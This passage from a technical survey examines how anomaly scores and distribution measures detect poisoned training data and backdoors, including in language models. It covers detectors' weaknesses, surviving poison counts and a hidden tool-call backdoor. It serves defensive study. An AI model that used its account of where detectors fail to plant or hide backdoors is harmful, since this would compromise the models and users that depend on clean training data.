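$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{density}_k(o)}{\text{density}_k(p)}$$

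The maximum in the first step keeps a few very small distances from producing an enormous density. A LOF near 1 means an example's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a much higher value marks an outlier. The poison near the deer would have a LOF of about 6, because its neighbours' regions are about six times as dense as its own. An ordinary truck would have a LOF of about 1.

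Like other neighbour scores, LOF fails when a poison's neighbours are also poisons. In a tight cluster of 250 poisons, with $k = 20$, a poison's LOF is about 1, however far the cluster is from clean examples. A $k$ above 250 would bring clean examples into the comparison, but a defender does not know how many poisons there are.

### Random cuts

An *isolation forest* measures how easily random cuts separate an example from the rest, without computing distances. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the data, picks a random coordinate, and splits the sample at a random value between that coordinate's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Outliers tend to need fewer cuts. The score is

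$$s(f) = 2^{-\bar{h}(f)/c(m)},$$

where $\bar{h}(f)$ is the average number of cuts over many trees, and $c(m)$ is the number expected for a typical point in a sample of size $m$. For a sample of 256, $c(m)$ is about 10.2. An example that needs 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that needs only four scores about 0.76.

An isolation forest works well for data such as spreadsheets, where each column has its own meaning. In an embedding, an unusual feature is often a combination of many coordinates, while each cut uses only one. If two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, a poisoned example with one high and the other low is very unusual, even though each value is within its normal range. The forest may need many cuts to isolate it.

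Severi, Boboila and colleagues used an isolation forest to look for poisons in records of network traffic in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023). The features were statistics such as counts of connections and bytes, not embeddings. They trained the forest on a clean 10% of the training data and tested it when 1% of the data was poisoned. The area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099, depending on the attack. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisons), was between 0.012 and 0.019.

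They conclude that the poisons are highly inconspicuous in feature space, but the two measures support slightly different conclusions. If 1% of the scored examples were poisons, a random ordering would give a precision–recall area of about 0.01, so the forest's ranking contained some signal. Flagging every example would give an F1 of about 0.02, so the threshold they used did not turn that signal into useful detections. A different threshold or detector might have done better.

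### Poisons that are too close together

All these scores normally flag examples that are too far from clean data. Poisons can also be abnormal because they are too close to one another, for example when an attack's poisons all share a trigger that the encoder responds to strongly. This happened in the encoder that Carlini and Terzis poisoned.

A researcher can look for unusually dense clusters by measuring each example's distance to its 20th nearest neighbour twice, first among clean reference data and then in the whole suspect collection. Suppose both distances are about 0.6 for a typical clean example. If a poisoned example is 0.6 from its 20th clean neighbour but only 0.1 from its 20th neighbour in the whole collection, it is no farther from clean data than usual, but its neighbourhood in the suspect collection is unusually dense. A filter that removed only examples with large distances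 would keep it.

Dense groups also occur in clean data. Web scrapes contain many copies of the same product photograph and many pages with the same legal notice. A defence based on density therefore needs a way to tell poisons from harmless near-duplicates.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, presented such a defence at the AAAI conference in 2026. It protects contrastive learning, and it scores examples using the embeddings of the model in training, not those of a frozen encoder. After each pass through the data, it does the following:

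1. It computes the density of each training example as $1/d_k$, the inverse of the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and takes the densest examples as candidates.
2. It measures each candidate's average distance to ten verified clean examples of every class, called anchors, and records the smallest of these averages.
3. It keeps as suspects only the candidates that are far from the anchors of every class, using a statistical model to split the high distances from the low ones.
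4. It compares the suspects with those from earlier passes and keeps the ones that recur, until the list is stable.

A method called label spreading then extends the list to similar examples that the density step missed, such as poisons near the edge of a cluster. Finally, the defence fine-tunes the model to push the suspects' embeddings apart, and training continues without those examples.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on three image collections with three contrastive methods, poisoning 1% of the training images. The table gives results for SimCLR under the CTRL attack, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. The comparison defence finds clusters with a standard algorithm, removes them and retrains.

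| Training images | ASR, no defence | ASR, cluster removal | ASR, DIFT | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

Much of this success comes from repairing the model. Without the fine-tuning step, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%. The model had already learned the backdoor by the time the defence identified the poisons, and leaving them out of the rest of training did not remove it. The final ASR is therefore a poor measure of how well density alone finds poisons.

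Zhu and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the distance between embeddings. The bound tightens as the backdoor gets stronger and the share of poisons rises, but it also grows with the number of training steps, so it is loose after long training. The clustering they observed in the embeddings is stronger evidence than the theorem.

The anchor step also limits which poisons the defence can find, because suspects must be far from clean data as well as close together. The density step would flag a tight cluster of poisons in the middle of a clean class, but the anchor step would then remove it as a false alarm.

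A defender who has already confirmed a few poisons can use them as a second point of comparison, as in the weighted vote of *SAGE*:

$$\hat{g}(f) = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cos(f, f_j))\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cos(f, f_j))}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified example $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and a larger $\tau$ gives the closest examples more weight. Suppose a suspect has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.7 to each of ten verified clean examples. The poison gets about 42% of the total weight when $\tau$ is 10 and about 85% when $\tau$ is 20. This score can flag a poison that is close to clean data if it is even closer to a known poison. It is less likely to help against a new attack whose poisons are in a different region.

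### Combining scores

Because each score misses some kinds of anomaly, some defences combine several. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a spectral score to protect language models that already contain a backdoor. Its detector checks inputs when someone uses the model, but the same calculation could score a training set.

The Mahalanobis part of the detector computes the distance at several layers of the model, with a shrunk covariance. It keeps the three layers where clean examples of different classes separate best, then takes the average or the maximum of the three distances. On BART, a language model, the full detector's AUROC against a rare-word trigger was 0.585 with the first half of the layers, 0.812 with the last half and 0.993 with the three selected layers.

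The spectral part looks at how one input's features change as it passes through the model. If $f_i(x)$ is the feature vector at layer $i$, they stack the differences $f_{i+1}(x) - f_i(x)$ into a matrix and compute its singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how much the changes spread in different directions. The score is

$$S_{\text{SS}}(x) = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The score is high when most of the change from layer to layer lies along a single direction, which they take as a likely sign of a trigger. The name "spectral signature" comes from Tran and colleagues, but this score needs only one input rather than a whole collection.

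The two scores have different scales, so Hu and colleagues subtract the mean of each and divide by its standard deviation, giving $\hat{S}_{\text{MD}}$ and $\hat{S}_{\text{SS}}$. The final score is a weighted average:

$$S(x) = \alpha\,\hat{S}_{\text{MD}}(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{S}_{\text{SS}}(x)$$

Across four attacks, four language models and three text datasets, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.981. It missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. In these tests the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, a much higher rate than those discussed so far, which may have made the backdoors easier to detect.

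Most of the detector's performance came from the Mahalanobis score. Hu and colleagues tested the detector on film reviews with and without the spectral score, in 12 combinations of model and attack. Adding the spectral score raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993 for the rare-word trigger on BART. In the other 11 combinations, it changed the AUROC by less than 0.013, and in two of them the AUROC fell slightly. A second score can catch particular examples that the first misses, but one large gain in 12 tests is weak evidence that it will help elsewhere.

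### Turning a score into a decision

To filter a dataset, a defender needs a threshold. The usual method is to score clean examples that are not in the reference set, choose an acceptable *false-positive rate* (the share of clean examples flagged), and set the threshold to match. For a rate of 5% with 1,000 held-out clean examples, the threshold is the score that 50 of them exceed.

The rate on new data will differ somewhat. With 1,000 held-out examples and a target of 5%, chance alone typically puts the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Any difference between the held-out examples and the clean part of the training set adds to this error. Hu and colleagues also aimed for 5%, and in their 16 tests on film reviews the actual rate ranged from 4.6% to 9.0% and was above 5% in all but one.

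A threshold fixed on clean data does not determine how many poisons the filter catches, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that it catches most of them. In the same tests on BERT, another language model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.903 against triggers based on sentence structure but missed 44% of the triggered inputs. Against triggers based on a biblical writing style, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.881, but it missed only 32%.

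Poisons are usually rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisons, and a filter has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 200 of the 250 poisons and about 4,990 of the 99,750 clean examples. Only 3.9% of the roughly 5,190 flagged examples are poisons, and 50 poisons remain in the training set.

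In general, if $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged examples that are poisons is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

In this case, half of the flagged examples would be poisons only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.2% while recall stayed at 80%. A threshold that strict is hard to set accurately with 1,000 held-out examples, since only two of them would exceed it. Such a strict threshold would also usually reduce recall.

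The false alarms matter less if the defender deletes the flagged examples than if people review them. Deleting all 5,190 removes about 5% of the clean data, which would be acceptable for many projects. Reviewing them is harder because only about one in 26 is poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues found that reviewers often fail to recognise clean-label poisons.

Real detectors' recall and false-positive rates vary widely around 80% and 5%. *RPP* (2026) reports these rates for several detectors against ten attacks. The table applies some of them to the same 250 poisons among 100,000 examples. The detectors in the table are the spectral method of Tran and colleagues and the activation clustering of Chen and colleagues. BadNets adds a small patch to an image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

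| Detector and attack | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisons left | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 50 | 4,988 |
| Spectral method, BadNets | 93.1% | 5.6% | 17 | 5,586 |
| Spectral method, WaNet | 59.6% | 8.8% | 101 | 8,778 |
| Spectral method, Narcissus | 12.1% | 8.5% | 220 | 8,479 |
| Activation clustering, Narcissus | 9.3% | 26.7% | 227 | 26,633 |

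Against Narcissus, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisons, so deleting the flagged examples would raise the training set's poisoning rate. Both shares could change with the dataset and the number of poisons, so the counts are only illustrations.

### Whether 50 remaining poisons matter

For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, so fifty in a dataset of about 95,000 could matter even though they make up only 0.05% of it.

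Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

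On these results, a filter that cut 250 poisons to 50 would probably have stopped the attack. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 1,250 documents, and a filter with 80% recall would leave 250 of them. Adding more clean data would not help much, because it would not reduce the number of poisons.

The number of poisons needed varies between attacks. Anthropic describes the 250-document result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again found that the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make hidden calls to software tools, and reports a much higher minimum. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisons, even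 when they made up a large part of the data, and it commonly reached 90% only with about 1,000 or more.

Other attacks need far fewer than 50 poisons. Carlini and Terzis made a model misclassify one chosen image with three, which would be a small fraction of those left behind. However, in *SAGE*'s tests of attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10, the 20 or fewer poisons that remained gave an ASR of at most 5%.

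The 50 survivors are the ones with the most ordinary scores among the original 250, so they may be weaker than average. When He and colleagues chose images that would lie closer to the target class, the ASR of the BadNets attack without any defence fell from 99.9% to 93.6%. The attack was still very effective, so we can't tell from the number of survivors alone whether they matter. The direct test is to train a model on the filtered data and measure its ASR.

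## Measuring how far two sets of embeddings overlap

A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can also compare the whole set of them with a set of clean examples. This means testing whether the two sets of vectors come from the same distribution and, if not, measuring how far apart the distributions are. Several measures can be used, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

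An artificial case with exact answers makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a clean embedding has 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Poisoned embeddings are drawn the same way, except that every coordinate has mean 0.2.

### Overlap and total variation

If clean examples have probability density $p$ and poisons have density $q$, the *overlap coefficient* is

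$$\text{OVL}(P, Q) = \int \min\{p(x), q(x)\}\,dx = 1 - \text{TV}(P, Q).$$

For a single number such as an anomaly score, this is the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share nothing. The *total variation distance* is

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

the largest gap between the share of clean examples and the share of poisons in any one region $A$.

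Overlap also limits how well anyone can tell the two groups apart. If an example is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the best possible guesser is right with probability $1 - \text{OVL}/2$, which is 54% when the overlap is 92% and 84% when it is 32%.

### The same poisons under three scores

In the artificial case, a researcher could start by comparing the two sets on one coordinate. Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0.2 apart overlap by 92%, so their histograms would nearly coincide.

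The distance to the clean centroid does little better. For clean examples, the squared distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14.1. The shift adds 0.2² = 0.04 per coordinate, so the poisons average 104, with a standard deviation of 14.7. The difference of 4 is small compared with that spread, so the AUROC is about 0.58.

Neither score uses the fact that all the coordinates shift the same way, but the sum of the coordinates does. The sum of 100 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 10, so the researcher divides the sum by 10 to get a standard deviation of 1. Clean examples then average 0, and poisons average 100 × 0.2 / 10 = 2.

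| Score | Clean mean (s.d.) | Poison mean (s.d.) | Overlap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 0 (1) | 0.2 (1) | 92% | 0.56 |
| Squared distance to the clean centroid | 100 (14.1) | 104 (14.7) | 89% | 0.58 |
| Sum of all coordinates, divided by 10 | 0 (1) | 2 (1) | 32% | 0.92 |

No score can beat the last one here. The ratio of the two densities at a point $x$ is given by

$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = 0.2 \sum_{j=1}^{100} x_j - 2,$$

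which depends only on the sum, so nothing else in the embedding helps to tell poisons from clean examples. The overlap of the full 100-dimensional distributions is therefore also 32%.

Reducing each embedding to a score can hide a difference between two sets but can't create one, because any rule that tells the sets apart by score could be applied to the embeddings too. The overlap on a score is therefore at least as large as the overlap between the embeddings, and it may be much larger if the score separates the sets poorly. A paper that reports 92% overlap on one coordinate, or on distance from the centroid, has shown only that the embeddings overlap by at most 92%.

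AUROC can also be 0.5 when the two distributions barely overlap, because it only measures whether poisons tend to score higher than clean examples. In the earlier example of plane photographs, the clean data clusters around −4 and +4 on one axis. If the poisons follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, a random poison is above a random clean example exactly half the time. The AUROC of the raw coordinate is therefore 0.5, but the distributions overlap by only about 6%.

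Overlap is easy to estimate from a histogram of one score, but not in 100 dimensions, where even cutting each axis in half would create 2¹⁰⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. Researchers therefore use other measures for whole embeddings.

### Measures that use the whole embedding

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between the two sets. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the definition as

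$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert \leq 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}[f(Y)].$$

The functions $f$ come from a family set by a *kernel* $k(x, y)$, which measures how similar two points are, and the limit on $\lVert f \rVert$ stops them from varying too sharply. In practice, nobody has to search for $f$. With $n$ clean examples $X_i$ and $m$ poisons $Y_j$, the usual estimate is

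$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq i'} k(X_i, X_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq j'} k(Y_j, Y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(X_i, Y_j).$$

This is the average similarity among clean examples, plus the average similarity among poisons, minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

The most popular kernel, according to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), is the Gaussian, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between pairs of examples. In the artificial case, that median is about 14. The average similarity is 0.608 within each group and 0.602 between them, so MMD² is about 0.012. With 250 examples in each group, that is about 35 times the variation expected by chance. MMD has no natural scale like a percentage, so its size is hard to interpret without a comparison.

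The estimate depends heavily on the kernel. With $\sigma = 1$, two typical points would have a similarity below 10⁻⁴³, and the estimate would be practically zero for both clean and poisoned data. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) describes how to choose the kernel most likely to reveal a difference. For the test to be valid, the researcher has to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest.

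With the kernel $k(x, y) = x^\top y$, MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages, which is 4 here. Chance variation in its estimate is about $\sqrt{8d}/n$ for $n$ examples per group in $d$ dimensions. With 250 examples per group, if the same total shift were spread over 10,000 dimensions instead of 100, MMD² would be only about 3.5 times the chance variation. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) cites experiments in which MMD similarly detects a comparable difference less often as the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed.

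The *Fréchet distance* replaces each set by a Gaussian with the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compares the two Gaussians:

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1 - 2(\Sigma_0 \Sigma_1)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures the shift in the average and the second measures the change in spread. Here the covariances are equal, so the distance is 4. Because the Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, it can be zero for sets with very different shapes. For example, the plane photographs clustered around −4 and +4 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.1 on that axis, and poisons forming a single broad bell curve centred on 0 could have the same mean and standard deviation.

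The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\text{pairings of } X \text{ and } Y} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - Y \rVert$$

Here $X$ follows $P$ and $Y$ follows $Q$. In the artificial case the distance is 2, because every point moves 0.2 along each of 100 axes. The distance is harder to estimate from samples. Two random clean embeddings are about 14 apart, and the nearest of 250 to a given embedding is rarely closer than 10, so the estimated distance between two clean samples of that size would be more than 10, when the true distance is 0.

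The *sliced* Wasserstein distance avoids this by projecting both sets onto many random directions, measuring the distance along each one and averaging. Distances along a single line are much easier to estimate. However, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the shift, so the average here is about 0.16, compared with 2 along the best direction. Tajalli and colleagues use a variant called discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, which measures the shift along directions chosen to separate the groups.

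### Cluster scores

The *silhouette score* treats the clean examples and the poisons as two clusters and measures whether each example is closer to its own cluster. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the other group. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score is the average over all examples. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means two tight, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 suggests that they are mixed.

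The artificial poisons have a silhouette of about 0.01, even though one direction separates them from the clean data with an AUROC of 0.92. The silhouette is low because the other 99 directions have no shift and contribute most of the distance, so the average distance is about 14.11 within a group and 14.25 between groups. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, from the silhouette alone that the poisons are hidden.

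The *Davies–Bouldin index* compares the width of two clusters with the distance between their centres. For sets $A$ and $B$ with centroids $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$,

$$\text{DB}(A, B) = \frac{S(A) + S(B)}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad S(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{z \in A}\lVert z - \mu_A \rVert.$$

A higher value means more overlap. In the artificial case, each cluster has an average radius of about 10 and the centres are 2 apart, so the index is about 10. The 99 uninformative directions again make the clusters look wide and therefore mixed.

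### Training a classifier to separate the sets

A researcher usually doesn't know the best direction in advance, but can train a classifier to look for it. This is the *classifier two-sample test*. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Label every clean example 0 and every poison 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
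3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the two distributions were the same.

If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the standard deviation of the accuracy in that case as about $1/(2\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}})$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 test examples.

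Suppose the researcher has 250 artificial clean examples and 250 poisons, and trains on 200 of each. A simple classifier scores each example by its position along the line between the two training averages. It would be right on about 81% of the test examples, more than six standard deviations above chance. Its AUROC would be about 0.90, close to the best possible 0.92. With only 20 training examples of each kind, the averages would be much noisier and the AUROC would drop to about 0.78.

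Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, used the held-out accuracy of a linear classifier to test whether two Gaussians with the same known covariance have different means. They found that the test's power improves with sample size and the shift between the means at the best possible rate.

Held-out accuracy also gives an upper bound on the overlap. No classifier can be right more often than $1 - \text{OVL}/2$, so a true accuracy of 81% means the overlap is at most 38%. Poor accuracy doesn't give a lower bound, because another classifier might do better. In the plane example, where the poisons are between two clean clusters, a linear classifier would fail to separate the poisons from the clean data, but one based on nearest neighbours would separate them almost perfectly.

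Accuracy is misleading when the groups have very different sizes. With 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisons, a classifier that calls everything clean is right 95% of the time. AUROC and accuracy on balanced groups avoid this problem. With a single train/test split, the examples used for training can't count towards the result. Cross-validation lets every example count by training several classifiers and scoring each example with one that did not train on it.

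### Detecting the set and detecting its members

As with the 250 shifted images in the earlier bell-curve example, it is easier to tell the two artificial sets apart than to tell which set a single example came from. With 250 examples in each set, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sqrt{1/250 + 1/250} \approx 0.089$, so the shift of 0.2 in a single coordinate is already about 2.2 standard errors. But if a filter on that coordinate flagged 5% of clean examples, it would catch only about 7% of poisons.

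More data widens this gap. With 2,500 examples on each side, the same shift would be about 7 standard errors, but the filter would still catch 7%. A p-value is therefore a poor measure of how well individual poisons are hidden, and a researcher should report an AUROC or an overlap alongside it.

Testing each coordinate separately can also produce false positives. Even with two clean sets, about five of 100 coordinates would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors by chance. In the artificial case, about 61 would differ by that much.

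The same gap between sets and individual examples appears in real embeddings. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to infer which images a model had trained on, a different problem from poisoning. They suspected that some benchmarks were too easy because the training images and the other images came from different sources. They tested this by embedding both groups with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and training a linear classifier to tell the groups apart, with five-fold cross-validation. They repeated this 1,000 times with shuffled labels to see which results could be due to chance.

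| Images compared | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate | MMD | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark: training images and later photographs | 0.949 | 81.3% | 0.0188 | 0.428 |
| Older benchmark: training images and AI-generated images | 0.729 | 24.0% | 0.0061 | 0.157 |
| New benchmark: projector stage | 0.583 | 9.5% | 0.0022 | 0.152 |
| New benchmark: image encoder stage | 0.554 | 6.3% | 0.0018 | 0.142 |
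| New benchmark: instruction tuning stage | 0.515 | 5.3% | 0.0016 | 0.137 |

The AUROC of 0.554 was statistically significant, so the two groups of 1,000 images differed. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of one group, the classifier caught only 6.3% of the other, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. The AUROC of 0.515 was the only one that was not significant.

The Fréchet distances are harder to interpret. They are almost the same for AUROCs of 0.583 and 0.729, and the distance is still 0.137 for the AUROC closest to chance. Sampling error probably explains part of this, because the Fréchet distance is positive even between two samples from the same distribution.

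### Comparing clean data with clean data

Every overlap measure needs a baseline, which is the same measure computed between two halves of the clean data. Without it, you can't tell how much of the value comes from the poisons and how much from the encoder, the number of dimensions or the sample size.

The next table shows why, using the artificial case with 250 examples on each side. The values are approximate averages over repeated samples. The biased version of MMD includes each example's similarity to itself, which the formula above leaves out.

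| Measure | True value, clean and poisoned | Two clean samples | Clean and poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD², unbiased | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| MMD², biased | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Fréchet distance | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | 10 | 22 | 9 |

A Fréchet distance of 25 is only 4 more than the 21 that two clean samples give, and most of that 21 is error in the estimated covariances. Even a silhouette of 0.01 could reflect a real difference, and comparing it with the baseline of 0 does not help much unless the researcher knows how much that baseline varies. Repeating the clean split many times gives this variation.

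The two halves should be the same size as the sets in the real comparison. With 1,000 examples on each side, the Fréchet distance between clean and poisoned samples would be only about 9, and the poisons would seem closer to the clean data than two clean samples of 250 are to each other. Miyamoto and colleagues' figures have this problem, since the older benchmark has 300 images on each side and the new one has 1,000.

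The baseline should also match the content of the poisons. If all 250 poisons are photographs of dogs, comparing them with clean photographs of every kind would mostly measure the difference between dogs and everything else. A better baseline is the distance between clean photographs of dogs and the same mixed set.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues include a baseline of this kind in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026). Their attack changes a trained model's weights rather than poisoning its data, but they use MMD to measure how visible the trigger is in test images. They pass the original and triggered images through InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, and plot the MMD between them as the trigger gets stronger. The baseline is the MMD between two halves of the original images.

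Their comparison has a weakness that would also matter for poisons. The triggered images are copies of the originals, while the two halves of the baseline contain different images. At a trigger strength of zero, the copies would be identical to the originals and the paper's biased MMD would be exactly 0, lower than the MMD between two different clean sets. A weak trigger could therefore score below the baseline and still be detectable.

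Suppose a trigger adds 0.08 to every coordinate of 250 artificial clean embeddings. The squared distance between the average of the originals and the average of the triggered copies is 0.64, whereas two separate clean samples of 250 would typically give about 0.8. The trigger therefore seems to have less effect than random sampling, even though the best direction would separate triggered from clean examples with an AUROC of 0.71. Using different photographs for the triggered and clean sets avoids this problem.

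### What a plot leaves out

Many papers show a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, either instead of a number or alongside one. A separate group of poisons in the plot is a reason to investigate, but poisoned and clean embeddings can differ greatly even when the plot shows no separate group.

With principal component analysis (PCA), this can happen even when half of the examples are poisons. Suppose the artificial embeddings had two more coordinates, unrelated to the poison, each with a variance of 9. The variance along the best direction would be only 2, so a two-dimensional PCA plot would show the two new coordinates instead, and the poisons would overlap with the clean data. The AUROC along the best direction would still be 0.92.

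*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* is more careful about its PCA plot than *IPBA*, which presents one as proof. It calls the plot a "sanity check" and claims only that the poisons do not form obvious outliers, without ruling out that a stronger detector could find them. Its embeddings have 512 dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out 510 of them.

The plot also compares only next states, without the states and actions that came before them. Each training record contains a state, an action and the next state, and the attacker changes only the next state. A poisoned next state can be ordinary by itself but wrong for the action before it. The plot can't show this mismatch, just as a plot of images without their labels can't show that a picture of a dog is labelled "cat".

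t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method that also focuses on near neighbours, would do little better. In the artificial case, distances between the groups are only about 1% longer than distances within them, while individual distances vary by about 7%. A poison's nearest neighbours are therefore poisons only slightly more often than chance, and the plot would probably show one mixed cloud.

Miyamoto and colleagues avoided t-SNE and UMAP for this reason. They used the direction that best separates the two labeled groups as the first axis of their plots, and PCA on what remained for the other two. This makes a real difference much easier to see, but it can also produce a false one. Fitting the first axis to two clean samples of 250 examples each in 100 dimensions, then plotting those same examples, would make the samples appear to separate with an AUROC of about 0.76. Fitting the axis on some examples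 and plotting others avoids this.

### Scores computed on a plot

A score computed from a plot has the same weaknesses as the plot, even though it looks more precise. Tajalli and colleagues reduce the victim model's 512 features to two t-SNE coordinates before computing the silhouette score and a class-conditional version of the Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI).

They designed CDBI for poisons that form separate groups according to their original class. Let $B_t$ be the clean examples of the attacker's target class, and $P_c$ the poisons made from class $c$. CDBI is the average of the Davies–Bouldin index over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of original classes:

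$$\text{CDBI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \text{DB}(B_t, P_c)$$

A higher CDBI means the groups of poisons overlap more with the target class, but one group can dominate the average. If eight groups each have an index of 0.5 and the centre of a ninth almost coincides with the target class, giving it an index of 50, the CDBI is 6.

Suppose the clean examples form a tight cluster at 0, and half of the poisons form a cluster at −5 and half at +5. Examples are 0.7 from the centre of their cluster on average. The average of all the poisons is also 0, so the ordinary Davies–Bouldin index is infinite, as if the poisons and clean data overlapped perfectly. CDBI, the class-conditional version, measures each cluster separately and gives about 0.28, which correctly indicates little overlap.

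The silhouette score is also misleading here. It would be about 0.8 if all the poisons were at +5. With the poisons split between two clusters and equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, it drops to about 0.36 because many poisons are now far from one another, even though they are no closer to the clean data.

WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, seems to be a real case of this. Its poisoned images form subgroups by original class in Tajalli and colleagues' t-SNE plots. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, WaNet has the third-lowest silhouette of nine attacks, at 0.382, which suggests it is fairly well hidden. The two attacks with lower silhouettes had attack success rates of only 30% and 54%, compared with 98.5% for WaNet. But WaNet ranks only seventh of the nine for overlap by CDBI, at 0.641.

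Tajalli and colleagues warn that the silhouette score can penalise an attack whose poisons split into groups. These rankings suggest that WaNet's split instead lowers its silhouette score, making the attack look better hidden than it does under CDBI.

They also checked how much CDBI depends on t-SNE. They recomputed it for 54 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, using the raw features, two PCA projections and 15 t-SNE runs with different settings and random seeds. Changing only the seed hardly altered the ranking of attacks, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.93. The t-SNE rankings matched the raw-feature ranking less closely, with correlations of 0.52 on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A ranking that is stable across t-SNE seeds may therefore not hold in the original feature space.

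The CDBI values typically varied by 12–14% across the t-SNE runs, and Tajalli and colleagues advise against treating them as absolute. WaNet's 0.641 is within 2% of the values for the attacks ranked just above and below it, so its exact rank is uncertain. Chance alone is less likely to have kept it out of third place, since the third-ranked attack has a CDBI of 0.868.

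## What happens to the scores when an attacker aims at them

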